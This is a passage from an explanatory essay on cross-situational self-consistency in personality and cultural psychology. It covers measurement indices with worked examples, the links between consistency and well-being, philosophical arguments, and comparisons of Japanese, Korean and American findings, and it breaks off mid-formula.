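# Self-consistency across cultures: how far people stay the same from one situation to another, and how much it matters

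## What self-consistency means and how it is measured

In personality and cultural psychology, self-consistency is the degree to which a person shows the same traits in different situations. Psychologists mostly study it by questionnaire. They ask people how talkative, kind or organised they are with friends, parents, teachers and strangers, then calculate how well the descriptions agree. The agreement is never complete, and is lower in some East Asian samples, particularly Japanese ones, than in American ones.

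Researchers disagree about what a low score means. A woman who calls herself lively and careless with her friends but quiet and orderly with her mother may lack a settled self. Church, Alvarez and colleagues (2012), in *Self-concept consistency and short-term stability in eight cultures*, trace this worry to Western theorists such as Erik Erikson and Sidney Jourard, who thought that a healthy person keeps much the same view of himself in every role. But she may instead have a settled self with a separate part for each relationship, each stable from year to year. A questionnaire that compares how she describes herself with friends and with her mother on a single day would miss that stability. Or perhaps she lives in a society that, unlike some others, doesn't teach consistency as a standard or care much about it.

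Researchers don't use one standard term for self-consistency. Locke, Church and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-Situational Self-Consistency in Nine Cultures*, list eight other names for roughly the same thing, including "identity consistency" and, for its opposite, "self-concept differentiation". (A self-concept is what a person believes about themselves. Researchers usually measure it with trait ratings.) The bigger problem is that "consistent" refers to different properties, and a person can have one without another.

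### Consistency, stability and if–then profiles

Cross-situational consistency is how well a person's traits in one situation or relationship predict their traits in another. The woman above has little of it. Within-relationship stability is how well her description of herself with one partner predicts her description with that same partner weeks or months later, and she may have plenty of that. An if–then profile is a stable pattern of varying by situation. For example, if she is with her mother, then she is quiet, and if she is with friends, then she is talkative.

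The idea of the if–then profile comes from the study of behaviour. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes a summer camp where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for six weeks, on average 167 hours per child, and recorded how each child reacted in five kinds of situation, such as a peer's teasing or an adult's warning. The researchers expressed each child's behaviour relative to the camp average for that situation. This removes what all children do (most of them presumably react worse to teasing than to praise) and leaves only what is particular to the child. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning; another was most aggressive when a peer made a friendly approach. If such differences were noise, a child's profile in one sample of occasions would not predict the profile in another, and the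 average correlation would be zero. It was .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly, helpful talk, so the profiles are real, though quite weak for some behaviours.

Mischel and Shoda also returned to observations of 63 American college students, whose conscientiousness researchers had recorded in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who thought of themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than the rest, but their if–then profiles were much more stable, with an average correlation near .5, compared with almost zero for students who saw themselves as variable. The finding covers only one trait in one small sample, but it suggests that people who say "I'm always the same" may be reporting something other than what a cross-situational score measures.

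### Traits and situations since 1968

These distinctions grew out of a long debate over whether traits predict much at all. Walter Mischel started it in 1968 with *Personality and Assessment*, a book that reviewed decades of disappointing results. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recalls one of them: Theodore Newcomb tracked how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp and found an average correlation between situations of about .14. Critics of traits put the ceiling for such correlations at .30, or at most .40, and concluded that situations matter more than persons. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter that defends trait theory (the view that people everywhere have lasting dispositions that show across situations), sets out good replies. Funder and Ozer reanalysed some of the most famous experiments on the power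 of situations, including those on obedience and on bystanders who fail to help, and found effects equivalent to correlations of only .36 to .42. Averages over many occasions are also far more predictable than single acts. Nor does having a trait mean acting the same way everywhere. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue, but the most talkative guest is probably the most talkative person in the queue as well. Mischel agreed that averages are useful but objected that they hide the pattern in how each person's behaviour varies across situations. Both sides now accept the basic facts. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite estimates that differences between people make up only 18 to 33 per cent of the variance in momentary expressions of the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional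 stability and openness to experience), and the rest is variation within the same person.

### The questionnaire and its two indices

Cross-cultural researchers have seldom had 167 hours per person, so they usually ask people to rate themselves on ten to forty trait words, once for each role. Church and colleagues, for example, gave 1,384 students in eight countries thirty adjectives, six for each of the Big Five traits, to rate from 1 ("not at all descriptive of me") to 5. The students rated themselves in general, and then with close friends, parents, professors, younger siblings or relatives, and strangers. About a month later, most of the students in seven of the countries repeated the ratings.

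Researchers usually turn such ratings into a score in one of two ways. In an example that illustrates both, Ann and Bo rate themselves on five traits from 1 to 7.

| Trait | Ann, friends | Ann, parents | Bo, friends | Bo, parents | Bo, parents, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Cheerful | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Organised | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Quiet | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
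| Calm | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The within-person correlation tells how far the traits that stand high in one role also stand high in the other. With $x_t$ and $y_t$ for a person's ratings of trait $t$ in the two roles, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Every column in the table averages 4. Ann's ratings with friends differ from that average by +2, +1, −1, −2 and 0, and her ratings with parents by +1, +2, −2, −1 and 0. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 8. The squared differences add up to 10 in each column, so r = 8/10 = .8, which means Ann is much the same person with her friends as with her parents.

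Bo's ratings of himself with friends are identical to Ann's, but when they are compared with his ratings of himself with his parents, the products add up to −7 and r = −.7. He describes himself with his parents as nearly the opposite of how he is with friends. When his two descriptions of himself with his parents, made a month apart, are compared, the products add up to 9 and r = .9. Bo is inconsistent across relationships but stable within one, and a researcher who had met him only once would have seen only the inconsistency. English and Chen brought this distinction into research on culture in 2007.

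The other index is the standard deviation of a person's ratings of each trait across the roles, averaged over all the traits. With two roles, the standard deviation (computed by dividing by the number of roles) is half the difference between the ratings. Ann's ratings differ by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so her index is 0.4. Bo's differ by 3, 1, 2, 4 and 2, so his is 1.2. This scale runs the other way, so a high score means low consistency.

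The two indices agree for Ann and Bo, but they can disagree. Suppose Cara rates herself 6, 5, 3, 2, 4 with friends and one point lower on every trait with her parents. Her correlation is a perfect 1, because the order and spacing of her traits are unchanged, yet her standard deviation index is 0.5, which makes her less consistent than Ann. Dan, who rates himself near the middle of the scale, gives 4, 4, 4, 3, 4 with friends and 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 with parents. His ratings barely change, so his standard deviation index is only 0.2, but his correlation is −.25. A correlation is informative only when a person's ratings vary from trait to trait, and Dan's hardly do. Church and colleagues reported both indices for this reason. They also found that the standard deviation index measures something stable about people, since scores a month apart correlated between .66 and .80, depending on the country.

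However, Baird (2006), in *On the Measurement of Intraindividual Personality Variability*, points out that response styles (habits in answering questionnaires) can add variance to such indices that is reliable but unrelated to personality. Someone who favors the ends of a scale will report a slight difference between how they behave with friends and with parents as a 7 and a 1, and will do so again next month.

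To measure an if–then profile, Church and colleagues averaged each student's ratings for one of the Big Five traits in each role, subtracted the national average for that role, and correlated the five differences with those from a month later. One Japanese woman described herself as less conscientious than the national average with her parents and more conscientious than average with professors, and her two profiles correlated .84. A Japanese man showed the opposite pattern, and his profiles correlated .54, which was about average.

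Bo's .9 does not guarantee a stable profile of this kind. If he had come back after a month and rated himself a point lower on every trait with his parents, but not with his friends, the correlation within that relationship would have been just as high as if nothing had changed. But his extraversion profile would have shifted, because it depends on the level of his ratings.

### What a single score mixes together

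Newcomb's .14 and Ann's .8 measure different things, so the second does not refute the first. Newcomb compared boys with one another on a single trait, while a within-person correlation like Ann's compares different traits within one person. Within-person correlations are much higher, averaging .43 to .71 between roles in the samples of Church and colleagues.

Part of the reason is that most people anywhere will call themselves kind sooner than lazy, whoever they are with. If the average ratings in Ann's class matched hers exactly, both with friends and with parents, her correlation of .8 would describe the class, and subtracting the class average from her ratings would leave nothing to correlate.

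Locke and colleagues base their whole argument on this. They call the ordinary score "raw self-consistency" and separate out the distinctive part, which is how far a person who is more outspoken than average with parents is also more outspoken than average with friends. They also consider injunctive norms, a person's beliefs about which behaviour other people approve of in a given situation. In their example, a student named Maria thinks that her parents and her friends both want her to speak up. If she obliges them, she will look consistent even if she has no disposition of her own to be outspoken. Social pressure therefore doesn't always make people vary, although some of the cultural theories assume it does. Alone with her algebra homework, Maria may sit, pace, swear at the book or put off the work. With friends or a professor she sits and works, because that is what people expect in both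 settings.

### Two terms from cultural psychology

Cultural psychology, the study of how cultures shape thought, motives and the self, offers two main explanations for differences between countries. One is based on self-construal, the way people see themselves in relation to others. Markus and Kitayama (1991), in *Culture and the Self*, contrasted an independent view of the self, as mainly a separate individual, with an interdependent view, as mainly a partner in relationships and groups. They associated the independent view with much of American and Western European culture, and the interdependent view with Japan and other Asian cultures, as well as with Africa and Latin America. It makes sense for people who see themselves mainly as partners in relationships to change depending on whom they are with. The contrast is probably too coarse. Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the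 'east–west' dichotomy*, needed seven dimensions to describe how cultures differ in self-construal, and found that cultural groups stress different ways of being both independent and interdependent.

The other explanation is dialecticism, a way of thinking that expects change and accepts contradiction, both in oneself and in the world. A dialectical thinker can be lively in one situation and quiet in another without feeling that either behaviour must be false. Church and colleagues measured dialecticism with twenty statements, some about whether both sides of an argument can be right and some about willingness to adapt one's behaviour to circumstances. Agreeing with the second kind is close to reporting that one varies across situations, so a link between dialecticism and low consistency is partly built into the measure unless the other statements show it too.

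### What the measures leave out

All these scores come from what people write about themselves. Bo says that he is quiet at home, but nobody has observed him there. Church and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also note that all their participants were students and that a month is too short to tell whether a self-description lasts. There is less evidence on what people actually do, and it may not match the questionnaire results.

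The scores also depend on which behaviours and situations the researcher puts on the form. Some behaviour, such as how loudly people talk or how much they gesture, tends to carry over from one situation to another, while attempts to impress someone depend on who that person is. The same people will look more consistent if the form lists more behaviour of the first kind. The choice of situations matters at least as much. Mischel and Shoda warn that variation across situations will look meaningless if the situations differ only in ways that the people in them find trivial. The camp researchers therefore began by asking children and staff to describe particular children, and collected the conditions they mentioned unprompted ("when someone teases him about his glasses"). Questionnaire studies generally fix the roles in advance. If Bo's form had asked about friends and classmates instead of friends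 and parents, he might well have scored like Ann.

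## The view that people everywhere need a consistent self

Trait theorists would expect someone like Bo, who is lively with his friends and nearly the opposite with his parents, to be unusual. Clinical psychologists in the tradition of Erikson and Jourard would expect him to be unhappy. Some philosophers go further and argue that a person needs a kind of unity to act at all. All of them mean their claims to apply everywhere, but evidence for one claim may not support the others, since people in every country could have consistent traits without needing them.

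### Traits that people carry with them

The argument from trait theory starts with genetics. Twin studies usually attribute 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people in the Big Five traits to genetic differences. Yamagata and colleagues (2006) compared twins in Canada, Germany and Japan and found much the same genetic structure in all three countries. People have the same genes at work and at home, so if their genes make them more outgoing than their neighbours, they should be at least somewhat more outgoing in both places, whatever their culture has taught them about how to treat a boss or a mother.

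Similar traits also turn up in very different societies. McCrae and colleagues (2005) had students in 50 cultures rate someone they knew well, and found the Big Five in most of them. But when Gurven and colleagues (2013) interviewed 632 Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, they found something closer to two broad dimensions, one of sociable and helpful behaviour and one of industriousness. I don't think this hurts the argument for consistency much, since it requires only that people have lasting dispositions of some kind.

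Timothy Church, who later led the eight-country study, drew such findings together in *Culture and Personality* (2000). He proposed that traits exist and help to predict behaviour in every culture, though perhaps less well where people see themselves as interdependent. This yields a prediction that could fail. People who are more talkative than their country's average with parents should tend to be so with friends too, and the correlation should be clearly above zero in every country. A bolder trait theorist might predict that it will be equally large everywhere, but Church did not. A lower figure in Japan than in the United States is therefore no embarrassment to him, while a figure near zero in even one well-studied country would be. (Locke and colleagues designed their 2017 study in nine cultures partly to test this.)

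As in the example of the party and the queue, the prediction is about people's order relative to one another, and their levels can still change. David Funder and Randall Colvin stressed this distinction in 1991, and an American study illustrates both parts of it. In *Trait Self and True Self*, Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues (1997) asked 193 students at the University of Rochester to rate themselves on 40 adjectives in five roles: student, employee, son or daughter, friend and romantic partner. The averages differed quite a lot between roles. On extraversion, scored from 10 to 80, the students averaged 54 as students and 64 as friends. They were most conscientious as employees and least conscientious as friends.

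Yet they largely kept their order. For each trait, Sheldon and colleagues calculated an alpha coefficient, which expresses how well a set of scores hang together. With $k$ roles and an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ between them, it is (in its standardised form)

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}$$

The alphas ran from .83 for agreeableness to .92 for openness. With five roles, those values correspond to average correlations between roles of roughly .5 to .7. These correlations are far above the .14 that Newcomb found at his summer camp, but his figure came from records of what boys did, while these students described themselves in all five roles in one sitting.

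Heritability, though, is better evidence for lasting dispositions than for sameness across situations. A person might inherit a tendency to be quiet in front of authority and noisy among equals. That tendency would last for life but make him less consistent from one situation to another. Trait theory also does not address whether inconsistent people are worse off.

### Consistency and mental health

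The idea that people without a consistent self are worse off goes back at least to the American psychologist Prescott Lecky, whose *Self-Consistency* was published in 1945, after his death. Lecky thought that people have one basic motive, to keep their view of themselves unified, and that conflict within that view causes emotional disorders. He argued that some bright students never learned to spell because they had come to think of themselves as bad spellers, and spelling correctly would have contradicted that view. Erikson later described identity as confidence in one's own inner sameness and continuity, and in other people's recognition of it. Jourard warned that people who hide behind their roles make themselves ill.

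None of these ideas obviously implies that a healthy person has the same traits with everybody. Jack Block, another American psychologist, interpreted them that way in 1961, when he asked students to describe themselves in eight relationships and calculated how much the descriptions had in common. He expected someone whose descriptions had little in common to be "an interpersonal chameleon, with no inner core of identity" (quoted in Pilarska and Suchańska, 2014, *Self-Complexity and Self-Concept Differentiation*). He also expected trouble among people so rigid that they treat everyone alike. But he found that the relation ran in only one direction, with more variable students more prone to neurotic symptoms.

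Donahue, Robins, Roberts and John developed the standard version of the test in *The Divided Self* (1993). Their participants rated themselves on 60 adjectives in the five roles that Sheldon and colleagues later borrowed, and the index was the proportion of variance that the roles did not share. Students with high scores tended to be more depressed and neurotic, and to have lower self-esteem. The project also studied a group of women whom researchers had followed from college to age 52. Those who described themselves most differently across roles at 52 were less well adjusted and had shown signs of poorer adjustment much earlier in adulthood. They had also changed roles more often, for example through divorce or a new job.

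In this longitudinal part, the researchers measured adjustment repeatedly but the division of the self only at the end. The results therefore fit the idea that troubled people come to see themselves as divided at least as well as the idea that a divided self causes trouble. People often cite them as the stronger evidence for the second idea, but the paper's subtitle refers to the effects of adjustment on differentiation.

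Sheldon and colleagues repeated the test to examine a rival explanation. They suspected that well-being depends on whether people feel authentic in a role, meaning that they experience their behaviour in it as freely chosen and their own. Students rated statements such as "I have freely chosen this way of being" for each role, and two weeks later completed five measures of well-being. The researchers defined inconsistency as one minus the average of the ten correlations between a student's five role descriptions. The last two columns of the table show how strongly authenticity and inconsistency each predict well-being when the other is held constant.

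| Outcome | Inconsistency alone | Authenticity alone | Inconsistency, given authenticity | Authenticity, given inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | .34 | −.39 | .22 | −.25 |
| Depression | .37 | −.38 | .17 | −.29 |
| Perceived stress | .38 | −.41 | .21 | −.28 |
| Physical symptoms | .34 | −.32 | .22 | −.19 |
| Self-esteem | −.42 | .48 | −.21 | .35 |

Inconsistent students were worse off on every measure. Controlling for authenticity removed about half of the relation between inconsistency and these measures, but the rest remained statistically significant, contrary to what Sheldon and colleagues had predicted.

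The results were different within a single role. Roberts and Donahue had reported in *One Personality, Multiple Selves* that middle-aged women were more satisfied with the roles in which they were closest to how they saw themselves in general. The Rochester students showed the same pattern, but when the researchers took authenticity into account, similarity to the general self no longer predicted greater satisfaction in any role, and in the student role it predicted slightly less. A student who is quieter at work than elsewhere, but feels that this is her own way of working, seems to be satisfied with the job.

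A second study, with 116 new students, added a measure of how far people felt that their roles made conflicting demands. Sheldon and colleagues concluded that people do best when they feel authentic, have little conflict between roles and describe themselves similarly in all of them. I put less weight on similar self-descriptions, because when all three predictors were included, inconsistency was clearly significantly related to only one of the five outcomes, physical symptoms. The other four coefficients were in the same direction but fell short of the usual threshold for significance, which may only mean that the sample was too small.

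### What else the index picks up

Kenneth Locke, who later led the nine-culture study, raised the more basic objection that the index might reflect how favourably people describe themselves. The easiest way to get a high correlation between roles is to claim good traits and deny bad ones in every role, and people who do that also tend to report high self-esteem. In *What Predicts Well-Being* (2006), Locke had 131 American students say yes or no to ten desirable and ten undesirable traits in each of four situations. Consistency correlated .46 with a combined measure of self-esteem and freedom from depression, much as in earlier studies. But it correlated .77 with the desirability of the self-description, and when Locke controlled for desirability, the .46 fell to .13 and was no longer significant.

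Locke then measured different kinds of consistency separately. Students who denied having the same bad traits in every situation felt better about themselves, while those who said they had the same bad traits in every situation felt worse and reported more physical symptoms. If consistency were healthy in itself, the second group should have benefited too. Locke gives the example of a therapist who tries to cheer up a client who was rude on a date by pointing out that he is also rude to his friends, his family and small children.

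This does not refute the mental-health argument. When Locke calculated consistency from the desirable traits alone, it still correlated .40 with self-worth. A person may well benefit from knowing she is kind or reliable wherever she goes.

Others have suggested that the important thing is how clear people are about themselves. In *The Divided Self Revisited*, Bigler, Neimeyer and Brown measured 133 students' inconsistency across roles and their self-concept clarity, which is how clearly and confidently people define themselves. Clarity explained a good deal of the variation in adjustment that inconsistency did not, and it also predicted adjustment better than inconsistency did among 31 psychiatric inpatients. Bo could score well on clarity, since he might know exactly what he is like with his parents and what he is like with his friends.

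Still, the basic correlation is well supported. *The divided self and psychological (mal) adjustment* (Bleidorn and Ködding, 2013) combined 54 samples from more than fifty years of research and found that people who vary more across roles are on average less well adjusted, although the link was weaker in less individualistic samples. It remains uncertain how much of this correlation reflects consistency itself.

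### Wanting others to see what one sees

William Swann, a social psychologist at the University of Texas, offered a reason why people might want consistency even when it does nothing for their self-esteem. In *Self and Identity*, Swann and Bosson describe the view he was reacting against. Many social psychologists of the 1960s followed the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared people to actors who stay in character until a scene ends and then take on a part that suits the next one. On that view, people mainly want approval and have no lasting self that their performance could conflict with.

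Swann argued that people also want others to confirm what they already believe about themselves, a desire he called self-verification. His best evidence comes from people with low opinions of themselves. In experiments he published with Stein-Seroussi and Giesler in 1992, participants chose which of two people to talk to, one who had supposedly evaluated them favourably and one unfavourably. Those with negative self-views tended to choose the unfavourable evaluator. Asked to think aloud while choosing, some said that this person seemed to know them, or that the conversation would go more smoothly with someone who knew what to expect.

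A wish to look good can't explain that choice, so Locke's objection to the correlational studies doesn't apply to Swann's argument. The reason for the choice also looks general, because people in any society need to be able to predict each other's behavior. When a shy person's friends expect him to be shy, he can predict how they will treat him, and they can predict how he will act.

But they need agreement between a person and each partner. If Bo's friends expect a joker and his parents expect a quiet son, everyone gets what they expect, and both of Bo's views of himself are confirmed. He has a problem only when his friends come to dinner at his parents' house. Swann accepts much of this. He and Bosson write that the self-knowledge people have in mind at a given moment can shift to fit the situation without making them feel inconsistent or inauthentic.

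### Acting as one person

Two American philosophers, Christine Korsgaard and Michael Bratman, give arguments that do not depend on how anyone feels. Korsgaard's, in *Self-Constitution* (2009), is the more ambitious. She asks what separates an action, such as voting, from something that merely happens in a person, such as a sneeze. She argues that for a vote to be a person's own act, it must come from the person as a whole, and not just from whichever impulse was strongest.

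Because people can notice an impulse and ask whether to act on it, Korsgaard argues, they need a principle for choosing among their impulses. If someone made up a new principle for each impulse, nothing would distinguish him from the series of impulses that pass through him, and there would be nobody to do the choosing. She concludes that his principle has to cover other occasions that are alike in the relevant respects, at least until he finds a good reason to revise it. By choosing on such principles, he makes himself into one agent. If she is right, anyone who acts, in any culture, is already committed to this kind of unity.

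David Enoch attacked arguments of this type in 2006. He asked why a person should care about being an "agent" in this special sense, when she might be content to be something very similar that lacks the unity. Korsgaard's answer is roughly that nobody has this option, because everyone has to choose what to do, and choosing has the standard built into it. Philosophers still disagree about whether that answer is enough.

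Even if it is, the argument does not require stable traits. It requires people to act the same way only when situations are "alike in the relevant respects", and being with one's mother may differ in relevant respects from being with one's friends. "Defer to your parents and tease your friends" is still a general principle. Korsgaard also expects people to have several practical identities, such as daughter, teacher and citizen, each with its own reasons for acting. She asks that a person bring them into some order when they conflict.

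Bratman's argument is more practical. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that people settle some questions in advance because they have little time to think and a great deal to coordinate, both with others and with their own future actions. A plan is useful only if the person can carry it out together with her other plans, works out the necessary steps in time and doesn't keep reconsidering it. A woman who promises her mother lunch on Sunday and promises her friends the same hours at the beach breaks the first of these requirements. But she can be noisy at the beach on Saturday and quiet at lunch on Sunday without breaking any of them.

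Following a plan sometimes does require a steady trait. Bratman later wrote about general policies, and someone who keeps to a policy of never acting on anger will seem calm to everyone he meets. But this consistency in behaviour depends on what the policy is. Another person could just as steadily follow a policy of speaking up among equals and keeping quiet among elders.

### One goal, different traits

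Consistency of traits, consistency of goals or values, and consistency of plans are therefore three different things. The philosophers make a serious case that everyone needs some order among their principles and plans, but the questionnaires measure traits.

Suppose Bo's main goal everywhere is for the people around him to get along. His friends turn awkward when the conversation dies, so he talks and makes jokes. His father loses his temper over interruptions and mess, so at home Bo says little and clears the table. His correlation of −.7 makes him look like Block's chameleon, but he has the same goal in both places. If he behaved the same way in both, he would fail in one of them.

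A person can also have consistent traits but conflicting plans. A man who is cheerful and obliging to everyone would score as very consistent on a trait questionnaire, but he may promise the same Saturday to his wife, his brother and his boss.

Bo's way of keeping the peace could cause him similar trouble. He might tell his parents that he will take over the family shop and tell his friends that he is moving abroad. He couldn't keep both commitments, and if he cares about honesty, he would have gone against that too. His ratings for "talkative" and "organised" could stay exactly the same.

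## The view that consistency is a norm some cultures teach

Bo's parents may see nothing odd in a son who jokes with his friends and says little at their table. If he joked the same way with his father, they might think him immature. The social psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama, who contrasted independent and interdependent views of the self, argue that people in much of the world would agree with the parents. If they are right, Block and Jourard mistook a norm that Americans teach their children for a condition of mental health.

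### Why adjusting can count as maturity

In *Culture and the Self*, Markus and Kitayama draw a person as a large circle, partly overlapped by smaller circles for mother, friends and co-workers. Some of what people know about themselves belongs in the overlaps, such as "I am very polite in front of my professor", and some belongs outside them, such as "I am creative". Everybody has both kinds of self-knowledge, but people who hold the independent view think "I am creative" is the kind that guides behaviour and reveals character, and treat politeness to professors as a detail. People who hold the interdependent view give more weight to the overlaps. To them, a student who is bold with her friends and meek with her professor is being herself in both cases, because both relationships are part of who she is.

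They think people everywhere probably know themselves as separate bodies with private dreams and feelings, and they don't claim that such a student lacks a self. They cite Gordon Allport's remark that people wake up sure of being the same person who went to sleep. So Erikson could be right that everyone needs a feeling of inner sameness, even if Block was wrong to look for it in trait ratings.

Markus and Kitayama describe adjusting as a demanding form of self-control, not as giving in. People who adjust control their own wishes and emotions instead of the situation. Japanese parents hope for a child who is *sunao*, roughly open-hearted and cooperative, and they don't think such a child loses any independence by cooperating. Markus and Kitayama quote the Japanese scholar Eshun Hamaguchi, who reported that Japanese people find blunt self-assertion childish. By that standard, someone who behaves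 the same way with everyone has failed either to notice whom they are with or to control themselves.

Their lunch example shows that little of this requires people to lack lasting traits or tastes. An American host asks his friend Tom what he wants in his sandwich, and Tom says turkey. Tomio, a Japanese guest, might not know how to answer, because he expects a good host to remember that he said last week he likes turkey more than beef. Tomio's preference is as stable as Tom's, but the two men differ over whether a guest should have to state it.

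In a 1994 article, *A Collective Fear of the Collective*, Markus and Kitayama argued that American psychologists had built their theories of the self on an American ideal, a person who stays free of other people's influence. Block's term "chameleon" is a fair example, since he could have called the same students tactful.

*Culture and the Self* includes many qualifications. The independent view may fit white, middle-class American men best. Quakers and small towns in the United States value interdependence, and artists in Japan may call themselves nonconformists. People with interdependent selves also adjust selectively. They attend closely to family, colleagues and others in their own group, and typically treat outsiders quite differently, which should itself make their behaviour vary. But much of the paper's case for the two construals rests on ethnography, proverbs and anecdotes, such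 as American parents telling a child to be grateful not to be starving and Japanese parents telling a child to think of the farmer who grew the rice. These examples illustrate the idea but don't show that any particular Japanese person is less consistent than any particular American.

### Interdependence and dialecticism

Interdependence gives Bo a reason to act differently with his friends and his parents, since they want different things from him. Dialecticism only makes him feel less need to decide which Bo is the real one, so he has less reason to act more consistently.

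Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett argued in *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999) that dialecticism comes from a Chinese folk philosophy in which everything is always changing, everything therefore contains its opposite, and nothing can be understood apart from what surrounds it. They contrasted this with a Western habit, which they traced to Aristotle, of assuming that a statement and its denial can't both be true.

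In one of their experiments, Chinese and American students commented on everyday conflicts, one between mothers and daughters with different values and one between wanting to have fun and having to study. The researchers counted an answer as dialectical if it found some fault or merit on both sides and looked for a middle way, for instance by saying that the mothers and daughters had failed to understand each other. For the family conflict, 72 per cent of the Chinese answers were dialectical, compared with 26 per cent of the American ones. For the conflict between fun and study, about half of the Chinese answers were dialectical, compared with 12 per cent of the American ones.

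In another experiment, students judged how plausible research findings were. Some read a single finding, for example that young people who feel close to their families have better social relationships. Others also read one that seemed to contradict it, that adolescents with weaker family ties are more mature. Americans who read both had more confidence in the more plausible finding than Americans who had read it alone. Chinese students who read both made more moderate judgments, and found the less plausible finding more believable than those who had read it alone. Neither reaction is very logical, since an argument against a claim shouldn't normally make anyone believe it more.

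All of this concerns arguments and other people's quarrels. Peng and Nisbett's readers had to infer that a person who sees merit on both sides of a family conflict will also accept being both shy and outgoing. That seems likely enough, but it needs its own evidence.

The two mechanisms can come apart. A diplomat may adjust to everyone he meets and lie awake feeling like a fraud, while a hermit may believe that all things change and have nobody to adjust to. They also lead to different expectations about questionnaires. If interdependence is at work, people's self-descriptions should change with the partner, above all where partners want different things. They need not change from one month to the next with the same partner. If dialecticism is at work, people should accept opposite descriptions of themselves even in a single sitting with no partner in mind, and they might well change over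 time too. (Later researchers measured both tendencies in the same people and compared how well each predicts consistency.)

### How Japanese, Korean and American students described themselves

Steven Cousins (1989) gave American and Japanese students the Twenty Statements Test, in which people write twenty answers to the question "Who am I?". Plain psychological traits, such as "I am optimistic", made up well over half of the American students' answers but only about a fifth of the Japanese students' answers. The Japanese students more often mentioned social roles or particular activities.

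Cousins also gave students a second form, which asked them to describe themselves at home, at school and with close friends. On this form, the Japanese students used plain traits more than the Americans did. The Americans qualified their answers, as in "sometimes lazy at home", apparently so that readers wouldn't assume they were like that in general. So the Japanese students could describe themselves with traits, and did so more readily when they knew which situation the question was about.

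This fits the picture of the overlapping circles very well, but it is weaker evidence about consistency, because Cousins counted the kinds of phrases students used. A Japanese student could write "cheerful" under home, school and friends and be perfectly consistent.

Kanagawa, Cross and Markus (2001), in *Who am I?*, tested consistency more directly by changing the situation. They had 128 Japanese and 133 American female students answer the same question in one of four settings: alone in a booth, with another student, with a faculty member, or in a group. The setting affected the Japanese women's answers more than the American women's. The Japanese women also described themselves more negatively.

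The women in this study described themselves in real settings, not imagined ones. But each woman took part in only one setting, so Kanagawa and colleagues could compare only groups. If every Japanese woman became more modest by the same amount when a professor was in the room, the setting would have a large effect, but the women would still rank in the same order, as trait theory predicts. It is also hard to tell whether a woman who writes modestly beside a professor thinks less of herself at that moment or is only being polite.

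Incheol Choi and Yimoon Choi, in *Culture and Self-Concept Flexibility* (2002), looked for contradictions in people's general descriptions of themselves. Korean students were more inclined than American students to endorse both a trait and its opposite, for example by calling themselves both outgoing and reserved. The students weren't asked how they behaved with different people, so this looks like an effect of dialecticism.

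But the result could have two other explanations. Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, and if that habit is more common in Korea, Koreans will endorse more opposites whatever they think of contradiction. A student may also have different situations in mind, so that "outgoing" means with her friends and "reserved" means with her teachers. In that case she hasn't accepted a contradiction, and interdependence explains the result.

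### Suh's comparison of Koreans and Americans

Eunkook Suh examined both how the same person varied from one role to another and whether that variation did any harm. None of the three studies above did both. Suh's work appeared first in a University of Illinois dissertation, *Culture, Identity Consistency, and Subjective Well-Being* (1999), and then in an article with the same title (2002). For the dissertation, 123 Korean and 84 American students described themselves in several social roles and reported on their well-being. One friend and one family member of each student also supplied reports.

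The article first compares individuals. People with more consistent views of themselves knew themselves more clearly, were more assertive, and were less affected by other people's perspectives in how they experienced themselves. That description will probably appeal to an American reader, but being less affected by other people's perspectives may not be an advantage in a place where a good host knows what a guest wants without being told.

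Comparing the two countries, Suh first found that Koreans described themselves less consistently across roles than Americans did. For each student, Suh calculated the correlations between the role descriptions and extracted the first principal component, the single profile that best summarises all the descriptions. The consistency score is the share of the variance that this profile accounts for. It averaged 64.0 per cent for the Americans and 52.8 per cent for the Koreans.

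These shares look high partly because they can't fall to zero. As Locke explains, the index is only a rescaled version of the ordinary average correlation. With $n$ roles and an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ between them, the share is

$$\frac{1+(n-1)\bar{r}}{n}$$

The formula is exact if all the correlations are equal, and approximate otherwise. With five roles, the usual number in such studies, descriptions that had nothing in common would still score 20 per cent. Solving for $\bar{r}$ gives an average correlation of about .55 for the Americans and .41 for the Koreans. With six roles the averages would be .57 and .43, so the number of roles makes little difference.

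A correlation of .41 is far above Bo's −.7. The typical Korean student was recognisably the same person with friends as with parents, though less so than the typical American, and many Koreans must have been more consistent than many Americans. This doesn't yet confirm Church's prediction that lasting differences between people show up in every culture, because some of the .41 reflects traits that nearly all Korean students claim in every role. But the result gives no sign that Koreans have a new self for each relationship.

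Some of the gap may reflect how favourably people describe themselves rather than how consistent they are. Locke criticised an index equivalent to Suh's for this reason, and the objection is stronger when comparing countries, because people in some countries praise themselves less.

A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each rating has a part that a student carries from role to role, with variance $s^2$ across traits, and a part that shifts with the role, with variance $v^2$. The expected correlation between two roles is then

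$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2+v^2}$$

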